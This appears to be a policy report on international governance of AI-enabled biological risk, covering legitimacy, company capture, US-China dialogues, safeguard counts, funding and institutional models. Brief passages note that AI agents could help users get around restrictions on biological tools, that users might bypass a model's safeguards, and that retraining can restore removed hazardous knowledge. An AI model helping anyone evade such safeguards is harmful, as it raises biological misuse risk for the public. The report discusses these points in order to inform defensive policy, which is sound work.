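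Bernstein (2015) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that the requirements for legitimacy vary with the community an institution wants to govern. That seems right for AIxBio. A foreign ministry may care most about who had a vote, while a DNA supplier may care more about whether the people who wrote the rules understand its business.

### What makes people trust international bodies?

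These arguments concern what should make an international organisation legitimate, but political scientists have also tested what affects people's views of its legitimacy. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg report a survey experiment with the public in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied their descriptions of international organisations in economic, security and climate policy, then compared how respondents viewed the organisations. Both procedure and performance affected those views. People responded to whether an organisation was democratic, expert and fair, although fewer of these qualities mattered for climate than for economic policy.

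Good results and an open procedure therefore don't fully substitute for each other. But the experiment measured opinions of intergovernmental organisations, and a company can think well of a body and still ignore its advice.

The same researchers surveyed 860 leaders from politics, the civil service, business, the media, research and civil society between 2017 and 2019. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), which they wrote with Verhaegen, compares leaders with the general public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Leaders generally had more confidence in international organisations than the public did. An AIxBio body made up of professors, officials and executives should therefore be careful about treating its members' approval as a sign of what the public would accept.

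### Do companies take over?

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the most discouraging evidence about multi-stakeholder bodies. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of research at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying 40 international initiatives that set human rights standards for companies, on subjects such as palm oil, mining, clothing and freedom of expression online. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies, and observed meetings.

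Companies and civil society both had seats on 98% of the main decision-making bodies whose composition was public. Governments had seats on 40%, and the people whose rights were at stake, such as farm workers and people living near mines, on only 13%. MSI Integrity concluded that companies had kept their autonomy throughout the design and running of the initiatives, and that the systems for detecting and remedying abuses were weak. The initiatives could achieve good results when companies wanted to change, but could do little once companies were no longer willing.

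MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives were useful for learning, experimenting and building trust, but it objected to relying on them to hold companies accountable, which it thought required public regulation. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic later published a reply, *Time to Bury MSIs? Not so fast*. One reason for caution is that abuses in these industries might have been worse without the initiatives, and a study of 40 initiatives can't easily rule that out. Some initiatives also operate where governments are unwilling or unable to regulate.

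None of the 40 deals with biological risk, and only one is specific to technology. AI companies may also have more reason to cooperate than a clothing brand does, because a pandemic would harm their own staff and customers, and a company could be ruined if the pandemic were proven to be linked to one of its models. But their interests would diverge from the public's when a safeguard delayed a release or lost them users.

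MSI Integrity's findings therefore support letting companies help with four of the five jobs an international body might do, but not letting them control the fifth, checking compliance. The AIxBio Global Forum's working group has ruled out checking compliance. The Forum also has too few publicly named members from large AI companies for them to dominate it by numbers. The danger of companies dominating is greater in a body like the Frontier Model Forum, where they are the only members, or in one that depends on them for information nobody else can check.

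### Countries without advanced AI

Countries that don't build advanced AI will still face its risks, which "will come for free", as a participant in the Forum's first meeting put it. Many of these countries are poorly prepared. In the 2021 Global Health Security Index, 178 countries scored below 50 out of 100 on systems for preventing deliberate biological events, according to figures displayed by NTI.

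These countries would bear some of the burden of prevention too. Many proposals would limit the riskiest tools and data to scientists at vetted institutions. A researcher at Oxford would easily qualify, but the people doing the vetting may not recognise a small university in Zambia. Poorly funded laboratories also benefit most from free tools. A body that designs access rules without these countries could protect everyone from misuse while making it harder for some of them to develop their own vaccines.

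Two meetings suggest how much recommendations can depend on who attends. RAND, an American research organisation, and NTI held a biosecurity workshop at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants came from "advanced industrial economies" and recommended measurable thresholds for action, safe test environments and technical access controls. A year later, a panel at India's summit discussed biological design tools. According to Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), the speakers thought India's scientific institutions were too varied for a single central authority and wanted to give more power to the institutions' own biosafety officers and information-security staff.

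The organisers had set different topics, so the comparison is loose. Still, measurable thresholds help mainly where somebody has the staff to test models and act on the results. The Indian approach starts with people who already work in the laboratories, and may be more realistic for most of the 178 countries.

### China and the unofficial talks

Excluding China would deprive a body of access to Chinese experts and, Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, could increase the danger of state weapons programmes. It is hard to infer a government's intentions from the biological tools it uses, and rival governments tend to assume the worst. If Americans say that AI is becoming enormously powerful and that China must not share in it, Beijing may start to suspect the United States of wanting biological weapons as well. That fear could drive an arms race even if neither side had planned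 one.

Experts from both countries have kept talking outside official channels, in Track II dialogues. Three of these have recently produced joint texts on AI and biology.

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) held a dialogue meeting in Beijing in November 2025, with people from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. The dialogue's two chairs signed a seven-point statement in February 2026. In it, NTI and CACDA call for cooperation on AIxBio and for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. They also agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

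INHR and CNAS ran a broader dialogue, which produced 20 recommendations to governments. INHR lists 15 endorsing organisations, including a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a military think tank in India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These organisations want each government to name an official contact for AIxBio safety and to share information about threats. CNAS helped draft the text but has a policy of not endorsing anything as an institution.

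The third text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. Its fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, gives the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories call on states, "the US and China in particular", to recognise that AI is spreading the ability to carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, and to commit to preventing them.

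They want the leading AI countries to be able to test for themselves whether a model would help someone misuse biology. They suggest tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest systems so that developers don't make the important judgements alone. They also call for comprehensive and mandatory DNA screening "as an immediate priority". For cyberattacks, they want a legal agreement on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release. They don't ask for one on biology, which they consider a slower-moving danger.

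All three groups support screening DNA orders, and two explicitly want it to be mandatory. They are more cautious about restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download. INHR recommends that governments consider whether and how to limit access to the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data. The London signatories want developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data but don't propose a ban on releases. The NTI and CACDA statement doesn't mention open weights. This may reflect uncertainty about what would work, but the subject is also commercially sensitive for Chinese companies.

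The agreement among the three texts is weaker evidence of a wider consensus than it may appear, because the field is small. Bengio and Yao also signed NTI's 2025 statement. Concordia AI endorsed INHR's recommendations and runs the evaluation working group with NTI. Organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who doubt the danger have less reason to come.

Unofficial talks can still prepare ideas that governments later use. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the London series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. It credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, though that influence is hard to separate from the governments' own reasons for signing. Building it also took patience. Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview with R. David Edelman, draws on seven years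 of one unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security.

The two governments have since begun to talk as well. They agreed to new discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). AI came up again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). An AIxBio body could now be most useful by giving the negotiators specific proposals that experts from both countries have already accepted, starting with DNA screening.

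### Where the 3% figure comes from

NTI says on its website that less than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. The page gives no source, but the figure matches a 2025 figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, examined more than 360 models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access as safeguards.

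Epoch AI's newer and larger study, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Only 3.2% of them had documented safeguards, but the rate was 95% among the most advanced general-purpose language models and 1.4% among the rest. The published percentages imply that these were 21 of 22 language models and 17 of the remaining 1,174 models.

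If a body persuaded every leading language model developer to adopt safeguards, the number of models with safeguards would rise only from 38 to 39. A forum of large AI companies could therefore do little to increase that number, though it could do a lot to improve existing safeguards. Such a forum wouldn't include universities, which produce most of the other models.

The 3% figure does make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the models are probably harmless, and a tool that predicts how well a drug dissolves doesn't need safeguards against terrorists. Epoch AI also used language models to extract the information from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the models found, but the models may have missed others, and some may never have been described in a paper. A better measure would count only dangerous tools, but it would still be worrying, because most of the potentially dangerous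 tools in the smaller survey that Chan and colleagues cite were fully open-source.

Existing safeguards may also not work. Epoch AI didn't assess whether any of them were effective, and further training can restore dangerous knowledge that a developer left out of an open-weight model.

### Reaching open-weight developers and universities

The body would do better to recruit organisations that many toolmakers depend on, because it could not hold a useful meeting with the makers of more than a thousand tools.

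The body could focus on developers of widely used base models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are modified versions of existing models, and 58 of these were built from ESM-2, a family of protein models. If the next popular base model had good safeguards, some models built from it might keep them. But only 87 models, about 7% of the database, were built from the four most common bases.

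Data may offer more control. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data limits these tools more than a lack of computing power does. The developers of 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences whose users must already register and accept terms. Operators of such databases could set conditions for the most worrying data, and the London signatories want governments to help protect it.

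Research funders and journal editors also influence academics. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for new managed access platforms, which would spare each laboratory from building its own. Funders can also make safeguards a condition of a grant. So a few seats for major funders, journals and databases would probably extend the body's reach more than the same number for individual toolmakers.

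Companies that release open-weight language models are fewer and easier to invite. Many are Chinese, and some already show an interest in safety. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that the United States and China should cooperate on open models because these models put every country at risk. He suggests that American agencies monitor online forums for signs of harmful projects and consider exchanging intelligence with China. Governments might accept common standards before they share intelligence. Either way, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers exchange models, would be sensible members of an AIxBio body.

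Large AI companies have some indirect influence over how biological tools are used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that AI agents can help people choose a tool, run it and interpret the results. A company that monitors its own agent could notice a novice doing this for a dangerous purpose, even if the tool had no safeguards. Monitoring wouldn't stop an expert who could use the tool without an agent, or a novice with a capable open-weight agent. Agents might also help users copy a protected tool or get around its restrictions, so the companies' safeguards matter even to toolmakers who have protected their own tools.

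### Private meetings and public trust

People talk more freely about risk when nobody will quote them. A company scientist can admit that a test is poor, and a Chinese expert can disagree with official policy. For this reason, the AIxBio Global Forum's evaluation group keeps its membership private and its discussions unattributed. But outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation is weak because the evidence was weak or because a company objected.

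The same problem affects published research. Epoch AI redacted the safeguard information from its public database because a list of unprotected models could help people who want to misuse them. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request the redacted information. The public cannot use the database to check the 3.2% figure and has to trust Epoch AI's count.

Informal secrecy can also cause serious problems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a case from 2026. After Anthropic released its Claude Fable model to the public, American officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and reach its offensive capabilities, but these concerns were passed along in back-channel conversations instead of through an established process. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company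 withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. Officials may have been right to worry, but users in other countries lost access without a chance to see or question the evidence.

A body can publish its conclusions without publishing its whole discussion. The London scientists talked privately, then published a signed text. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, two American non-profits, held a roundtable in June 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), published the following January, summarises the findings and policy options. Both approaches protect individual speakers while letting outsiders criticise the conclusions.

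Publishing a body's rules would also help, and would reveal nothing hazardous. The body can state how it picks members and topics, who approves a text, how it records dissent, and how many participants come from companies, governments and universities. Readers could then see whether one group had an unusual amount of power, though they couldn't tell whether the group had used that power.

Declarations of interest address the narrower problem of overlapping roles, such as Sarah Carter's work for both NTI and CEPI. In such a small field, these roles are often unavoidable and sometimes useful, but readers should know about them. Members whose names are confidential can declare their interests to the secretariat, which should exclude them from decisions that affect their employers. A declaration means little without such a consequence, and delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed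 to agree on this point.

Outside review is the strongest safeguard where the evidence is hazardous. The body could show the full material to a few experts who had no part in the work, then publish their judgement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This resembles STREAM's use of third parties to vouch for sensitive details. It would largely meet Buchanan and Keohane's demand for reliable information, provided that someone other than the body's leaders chose the reviewers and that the reviewers could publish their disagreements.

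The public would still have to trust experts they can't question. That is reasonable for a voluntary reporting template, which companies and governments can judge on its merits. It is much harder to defend when the body denies a scientist access to a tool, and anyone denied access should at least get reasons and a chance to appeal. Reviewers also become involved too late to influence which dangers the members study, so countries and laboratories with different priorities need to take part when the body sets its agenda.

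## Who pays, and which bodies last?

A body that wants poorer countries and university laboratories to help set its agenda will usually have to pay for their travel. It also needs people to maintain its software, answer governments' questions and look after any sensitive data, perhaps for decades. Most AIxBio bodies are too young for anyone to know whether they can sustain this. But some of their finances are public, and political scientists have studied how hundreds of older international organisations survived or failed.

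### Five kinds of money

| Source | Effect on independence | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | Free the body from governments and companies, but not from the donor | Can arrive quickly; often end within a few years |
| Company fees | Make it harder to criticise the companies that pay | Steady while companies see a benefit |
| Endowment | Leaves the donor little leverage once it has paid | Provides a modest income indefinitely; hard to raise |
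| Voluntary gifts from states | Let each state choose the projects it likes | Uncertain, and often tied to one project |
| Assessed contributions | Spread the cost among all members, though the largest payers have more influence | Predictable if states pay on time |

The conditions on a gift can matter as much as who gives it. Staff have to spend an earmarked grant on the donor's chosen project, but they can spend an unrestricted grant on whatever they think most useful, including accounting and software maintenance, which appeal to few donors. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, a recommendation to donors, favoured unrestricted money for IBBIS's first three years because the organisation was new. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists grants of about $750,000 to $6.5 million, several of them for "general support", including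 one to SecureBio.

Philanthropies can also leave a field suddenly. Yang writes in *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* that the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security "has devastated the field". In March 2025 another funder, Breakthrough Energy, abruptly closed its climate policy programme. Founders Pledge provided $3.5 million the next month so that former staff could continue the work in a new organisation. Yang works for Founders Pledge, which has an interest in making its grants look essential, but the case shows that keeping a programme's work going can depend on a second donor being ready to act.

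### What $3 million buys

NTI approached Founders Pledge in 2023 with the idea for IBBIS and received $3 million to start it. IBBIS's later budget for a single employee gives a rough idea of how long such a grant lasts. In IBBIS's funding appeal, *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, the applicant first asked for $100,000 to hire someone to persuade DNA suppliers to screen, then raised the request to $190,000 because the first sum was too little to cover travel and marketing.

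Suppose a new body receives $3 million, hires ten people on its first day and raises nothing else, and that its costs don't rise. The calculation is the grant divided by the annual cost of the staff:

| Cost per person per year | Annual cost of ten staff | How long $3 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.0 million | 3 years |
| $150,000 | $1.5 million | 2 years |
| $190,000 | $1.9 million | 1 year 7 months |

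Most new bodies hire gradually. With only five staff in the first year, the middle estimate rises to two and a half years. But the director would need to start raising money long before then, because good staff will look for other jobs if they see the grant running out.

If the body could safely spend 4% of its endowment a year, it would need $37.5 million to pay the same ten people $150,000 each, or 12.5 times IBBIS's launch grant. This is one reason endowments suit narrow tasks, such as IBBIS's custody of the data on AI-redesigned proteins, better than whole organisations.

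IBBIS's first three years end in February 2027. In the 12 months before the appeal, it raised money mainly from Sentinel Bio. In July 2025, Sentinel granted $36,000 and promised to match up to $175,000 of industry contributions to a consortium that classifies DNA sequences by risk. IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of the match, so if Sentinel matches contributions dollar for dollar, companies have contributed at least $140,000. Sentinel made another grant in May 2026 but hasn't published the amount.

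This money paid mostly for the consortium, policy advocacy and work on standards. Apart from small sums for overheads, none of it supported the development or adoption of the Common Mechanism, IBBIS's best-known product, which it gives away. Four people worked on the software, some part-time or on fellowships, and nobody worked full-time on getting suppliers to use it. IBBIS therefore had to raise money separately to promote the software.

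The appeal raised enough to hire someone, and the early results are encouraging. IBBIS reports only percentages, but the smallest whole numbers that fit them are a rise from 28 to 34 organisations using or considering the tool in one quarter. Half of the new organisations were in China. The number already using it grew by 25%, partly because there were few to begin with. IBBIS says suppliers take a median of seven months to adopt the tool after first contact, so one year's funding would barely cover one round of recruitment and the start of another.

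Sentinel's support has made much of this possible, and its staff may judge the field's needs very well. But Sentinel also funded the modelling behind the target of getting 80% of suppliers to screen, and the person who built IBBIS's tool now runs Sentinel's DNA security programme. IBBIS would find it awkward to disagree publicly with Sentinel about any of this.

### Starting with several donors

WINS, the nuclear security institute in NTI's 2024 comparison, suggests one way to reduce that dependence. NTI helped to launch it in Vienna in 2008, with early money from NTI, a private foundation and the US Department of Energy, and it had been operating for 16 years by the time of the comparison. WINS works with people who run nuclear sites. Governments have a direct interest in those people's competence, so WINS had potential donors that an AIxBio body may struggle to find. Its history also shows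 that NTI can step back from an organisation it helped to create.

CEPI, which finances vaccine research, started in 2017 with about $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, roughly 150 times IBBIS's launch grant. With several large donors, CEPI could probably survive the loss of any one. But it sought $3.5 billion for the five years from 2022, and its main fundraising summit that March raised only a little over $1.5 billion.

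CEPI is an imperfect model for a body that writes guidance. A finance minister can see what a vaccine is for, and voters may thank the government that paid for it, but few voters will hear of a reporting template. CEPI's scale is therefore less relevant to AIxBio than its mix of government and philanthropic funding, which a body with a budget of $2 million could copy.

### When states don't pay their dues

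Intergovernmental organisations can't always collect their members' dues in time. In early 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had so little cash that its support unit could extend staff contracts only to the end of April. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reproduces an appeal warning member states that decisions they had made a few months earlier were "in serious jeopardy". The UN also needed the money in advance to organise that December's annual meeting.

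The amounts were tiny by government standards, which was part of the problem. An official who forgets to pay a small bill faces little pressure at home, but enough unpaid bills can stop the Convention's work. In 2018 members created a working capital fund to help with cash shortages, but made contributions voluntary. The UN also publishes regular summaries of who has paid (UNODA, *Latest Information*).

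The Biological Weapons Convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five support unit officials and an intern as the secretariat for a meeting of 119 delegations.

States pay for much of the Convention's practical work through separate, voluntary contributions. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes gifts that support preparations for the next review conference and help African governments put the treaty into national law. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in Africa and the Asia-Pacific* (2026) records a C$4.5 million agreement that funds similar help, including legal advice and training, until March 2029. The event for the Convention's fiftieth anniversary also relied on EU money. This explains why the Netherlands and others resisted the American attempt to exclude outside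 donors from the proposed cooperation fund.

The Canadian agreement gives the people doing the work three years of assured funding, which is longer than many philanthropic grants last. But a state that wants expert advice on AI can't redirect money that Canada has promised for training in Africa. A treaty body that depends on such donations may follow its donors' preferences and neglect the work its members agreed on.

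WHO had the same problem on a far larger scale. Dues had fallen to less than a fifth of its income, and donations made up most of the rest. When the United States, its largest donor, announced that it would leave, WHO had to plan for a smaller budget. Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal* gives the proposed base budget for 2026–2027 as $4.27 billion, 14% less than the $4.97 billion for 2024–2025. In May 2025, member states approved about $4.2 billion and agreed to raise their dues by 20%.

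Higher dues will make WHO less vulnerable to the next departure. In the meantime, a new programme on AI and biology would have to compete with established programmes that are losing staff. A biosecurity group that joined WHO for financial security would be joining at a bad time, unless it brought its own money.

### How international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had died by 2015. It included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. People may think of international organisations as permanent because governments create them with great ceremony and often let them end quietly.

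An organisation counted as dead if another had replaced or absorbed it, if its members had dissolved it or let its treaty expire, or if it had been inactive for ten years. The average age at death was 23 years. About a fifth of the deaths came within ten years of founding, and half within twenty.

Some organisations' work continued after they died. States replaced 61 of them with successors and merged another 40 into other bodies, so nearly half of the deaths were reorganisations. They formally dissolved 58 and let 48 fade away. For someone deciding where to put an AIxBio body, fading away is the most worrying outcome, because it may leave nobody responsible for the body's tools or data.

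Organisations with worldwide membership and broad functions survived better than regional or narrow ones, probably because they could shift to other work when one subject lost support. Technical and scientific organisations were also more likely than others to survive, while security organisations were less likely to. An AIxBio body would be technical and global but also narrow, with a security purpose, so these findings don't clearly predict whether it would last. They are also correlations, and a broad organisation may last because powerful states valued it from the start, rather than because it is broad.

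Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of organisations ending, and that new organisations, those with few members and those without central structures were least likely to survive them. This suggests a risk in NTI's minilateral approach, because a small group of states can begin sooner but is more vulnerable if a war or a change of government removes one of them before others join.

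### Organisations that exist but do little

Counting only deaths makes international organisations look healthier than they are, because an organisation can keep operating without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for such cases among international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it met internally at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals, as a "zombie" if it operated more or less regularly but fell short of those goals, and as dead if it never met and showed no visible activity. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

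Gray's explanation is that organisations did better when their secretariats could attract talented staff, partly by being somewhere they wanted to live, and when those staff had some freedom to make policy. The percentages come from economic bodies, many of them regional trade groups, so they may not apply to biosecurity. But the explanation fits IBBIS's choice of Geneva, where many diplomats and international officials already live, and it makes the loss of IBBIS's lead toolmaker look more serious than a budget gap.

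Partnerships between governments, companies and non-profits have a similar record. Philipp Pattberg and colleagues studied more than 300 that registered with the UN around the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. More than a third were inactive or had no measurable output. Announcing a partnership at a summit takes little money or effort and brings immediate publicity, so many partners unsurprisingly lost interest once they went home. Partners in AIxBio groups launched at AI summits face the same temptation to announce a group and then neglect it.

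### Is a body safer inside the UN?

A UN home would probably help an AIxBio body survive in name, though its supporters often assume it would secure the body's future. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that major organisations die much less often than minor ones, and identified only 21 major ones that had died since 1815. Losing a powerful member isn't necessarily fatal. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, one departure can make no difference to an organisation's lifespan, though several raise the risk of death, and the exit of a region's dominant state can even prompt useful reforms. WHO's higher dues may be one such reform. But Argentina has also announced that it will leave WHO, so the US withdrawal may not be an isolated case.

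An AIxBio body inside a major organisation would probably be a unit or programme that the parent could close. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies created by other intergovernmental organisations from the sample of 561, but cites earlier research which found that such bodies died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations that states had founded directly. The low death rate of large UN agencies is therefore weak evidence that a small office inside one would last.

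An international body can also survive without doing much. The Biological Weapons Convention's annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days. Delegates couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they adopted their report and closed the meeting on the first day. They scheduled four meetings for 2026, so the Convention was in no danger of disappearing, but its survival would have been of little use to a group that had prepared a proposal on AI for the December meeting.

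Hosting by a foundation has its own risks. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Activities, functioning, and finances* (2025) explains that the landmine treaty's members asked a Geneva demining centre, the GICHD, to set up their support unit in 2001 and encouraged states to contribute voluntarily. The arrangement has lasted a quarter of a century, longer than the dead organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data lasted on average. But GICHD's accounts for 2025 show only about 2.1 million francs of its own capital, with slightly more in restricted funds. A host with reserves that small couldn't support another body for long if donors stopped paying.

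### Are independent bodies fragile?

Independent bodies can also last. The IFRS Foundation, a non-profit that writes international accounting standards, ended 2025 with reserves of £49.2 million, after cutting costs and postponing some recruitment and technology spending (IFRS Foundation, 2026). Its income includes contributions from many jurisdictions. The reserves give it time to adjust when a payment is late, which the Biological Weapons Convention didn't have in 2017.

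Investors and regulators use the IFRS Foundation's standards every working day, so many people have a reason to keep the foundation running. An AIxBio body would also need to provide something people use regularly. Screening software built into suppliers' ordering systems might qualify, because suppliers would notice at once if nobody updated it, whereas few people would notice if a horizon scan came out six months late. A new IBBIS user in Latin America has this kind of built-in software and screens every order automatically.

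Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted deaths among intergovernmental organisations, but nobody seems to have done the same for independent biosecurity foundations, so we cannot say which form dies more often. People are also more likely to remember the foundations that succeeded. Still, the cases suggest that the number of donors, the size of the reserves and the conditions on the money matter at least as much as legal form. An independent body with five donors and a year's costs in reserve may be safer than a UN programme that depends on one government's gift.

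### Early signs of decline

In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own recent past, since some organisations are naturally busier than others. If meetings continue while outputs fall, the organisation is probably stagnating. If both fall for several periods, it is probably in decline. A quiet period can still be worth paying for. The body that administered Marshall Plan aid in Europe produced less and less in the late 1950s, but governments kept meeting there, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD.

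Financial trouble can appear before output falls. One test is whether the body could pay its core staff for a year if its largest donor left. Another is whether anyone funds the work the body considers most important, or only the projects donors prefer. Based on the published figures, IBBIS would struggle with the second test, even though its software is gaining users. A few smaller donors giving unrestricted money could make a large difference.

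It is harder to judge whether a body is better off when its founder never leaves. NTI gives the AIxBio Global Forum staff, contacts and an office, and a separate organisation would have to pay for its own accountants and lawyers before it did any biosecurity work. But as long as the Forum belongs to NTI, other donors have less reason to support it, because they can't be sure who will decide how to spend their money. If the Forum has neither a separate budget nor a new date for independence by mid-2027, they could reasonably conclude that NTI no longer intends to give up control.

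Anyone trying to rescue a weak organisation needs to know whether it lacks money or agreement among its members. Gray distinguishes organisations whose members won't authorise action from those whose staff can't carry it out, and warns that extra resources can't settle disputes between member states. IBBIS's main problem is staff capacity, and one additional employee seems to have helped it reach more suppliers within months. The Convention's support unit would also benefit from more staff, but doubling its budget wouldn't have extended the December 2025 meeting to a second day.

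## Can a private body gain official force without becoming a UN agency?

A secure budget can keep a private body running, but it doesn't oblige governments or companies to follow the body's advice. Sport, medicines, vaccines and banking each have an organisation that gained official standing or force without becoming a UN agency. The banking organisation belongs to governments but has no founding treaty, while the other three mix public and private members.

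| Body | Founded | Legal form | Seats | Decision rule | Route to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) | 1999 | Swiss foundation | Sport and governments in equal numbers | Two thirds of the board to amend its code, including a majority on each side | Sports bodies' own rules, and a UNESCO treaty |
| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | 1990 | Swiss association since 2015 | Drug regulators and industry associations | Consensus; if that fails, regulators alone vote on guidelines | Regulators apply the guidelines at home |
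| Gavi | 2000 | Swiss foundation that replaced a UNICEF-hosted partnership | 28, for institutions and unaffiliated individuals | Consensus; otherwise two thirds | None; it attaches conditions to grants |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 1989 | Intergovernmental body without a treaty | Member governments and two regional organisations | Consensus | National laws, with published reviews as pressure |

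### WADA and the UNESCO treaty

The International Olympic Committee and a large group of governments set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in November 1999, after doping scandals had damaged the credibility of elite sport. Sports federations could ban athletes from competing, which governments could not, but they needed governments to search luggage and control the sale of drugs. The founders therefore split WADA's seats and costs equally between the two sides.

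WADA adopted its first World Anti-Doping Code in 2003. Olympic sports federations had a strong reason to sign it, because those that refused could lose their place in the Games. Many governments couldn't legally bind themselves to a private foundation's document, so they negotiated a treaty through UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's members adopted the treaty in October 2005, and it took effect in February 2007, a little over seven years after WADA's founding. More than 190 states have joined it.

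The treaty's drafters had to give legal support to technical rules that keep changing, which is also a problem for AIxBio. States that join commit to the Code's principles, but the Code itself is attached only for information and doesn't bind them. The list of banned drugs, however, is part of the treaty. When WADA changes the list, UNESCO notifies the member states, and the change stands unless two thirds of them object within 45 days. A private foundation can in effect amend a treaty every year, and governments keep a right of refusal that would be hard to use. A treaty on DNA screening could handle a list of sequences of concern the same way, though parts of that list might have to stay confidential.

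A country can join the treaty without being ready to apply the rules. A new edition of the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026), WADA's president said in early December that more than 60 countries hadn't finished preparing for it.

WADA's worst financial problem is that the United States has withheld its dues since 2024, mainly because it objects to how WADA handled positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers before the Tokyo Olympics. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts the debt at $11.4 million. Russia hasn't paid either, and blames sanctions and banking restrictions. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, which keeps either side from buying control but means WADA can lose a second dollar for every dollar a government withholds. The American dues for 2026 were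 about 8% of that year's budget, and with the matching money the loss could reach 15%. WADA has already cut research funding, left posts vacant and moved meetings online.

WADA also supervises the organisations that govern it, which has long caused trouble. It began reforming its governance in 2016, the year of the scandal over Russia's state-sponsored doping. The reforms strengthened the role of athletes, and 33 of the 38 board members voted for one set of changes, according to LawInSport's *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. Some conflicts of interest lasted much longer. Until recently, the host country's anti-doping agency could help choose which athletes to test at many major events. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports that a WADA working group recommended giving that choice to an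 independent body, as the Olympics already did. An AIxBio body would face the same difficulty if it relied on each country's testing institute to judge that country's AI companies.

### ICH: companies draft, regulators decide

ICH writes technical guidelines for testing and approving medicines. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States started it in 1990, when a company that wanted to sell a drug in all three markets often had to repeat studies for each regulator. Its procedure has five steps:

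1. Experts from regulators and industry work on a technical document until they agree.
2. ICH's members confirm the agreement, and the regulators turn the document into a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the experts revise the text.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

ICH doesn't have to punish companies that ignore its guidelines, because drug regulators can delay or refuse their applications to sell a drug. One of ICH's best-known products is a common format for those applications, which its members agreed on in 2000. The EU and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. A reporting template for biological evaluations would do a similar job but with much less force, because most government AI institutes can't keep a product off the market, as drug regulators already could when ICH began.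 DNA screening will be closer to the ICH model once the American certification rules take full effect in 2027.

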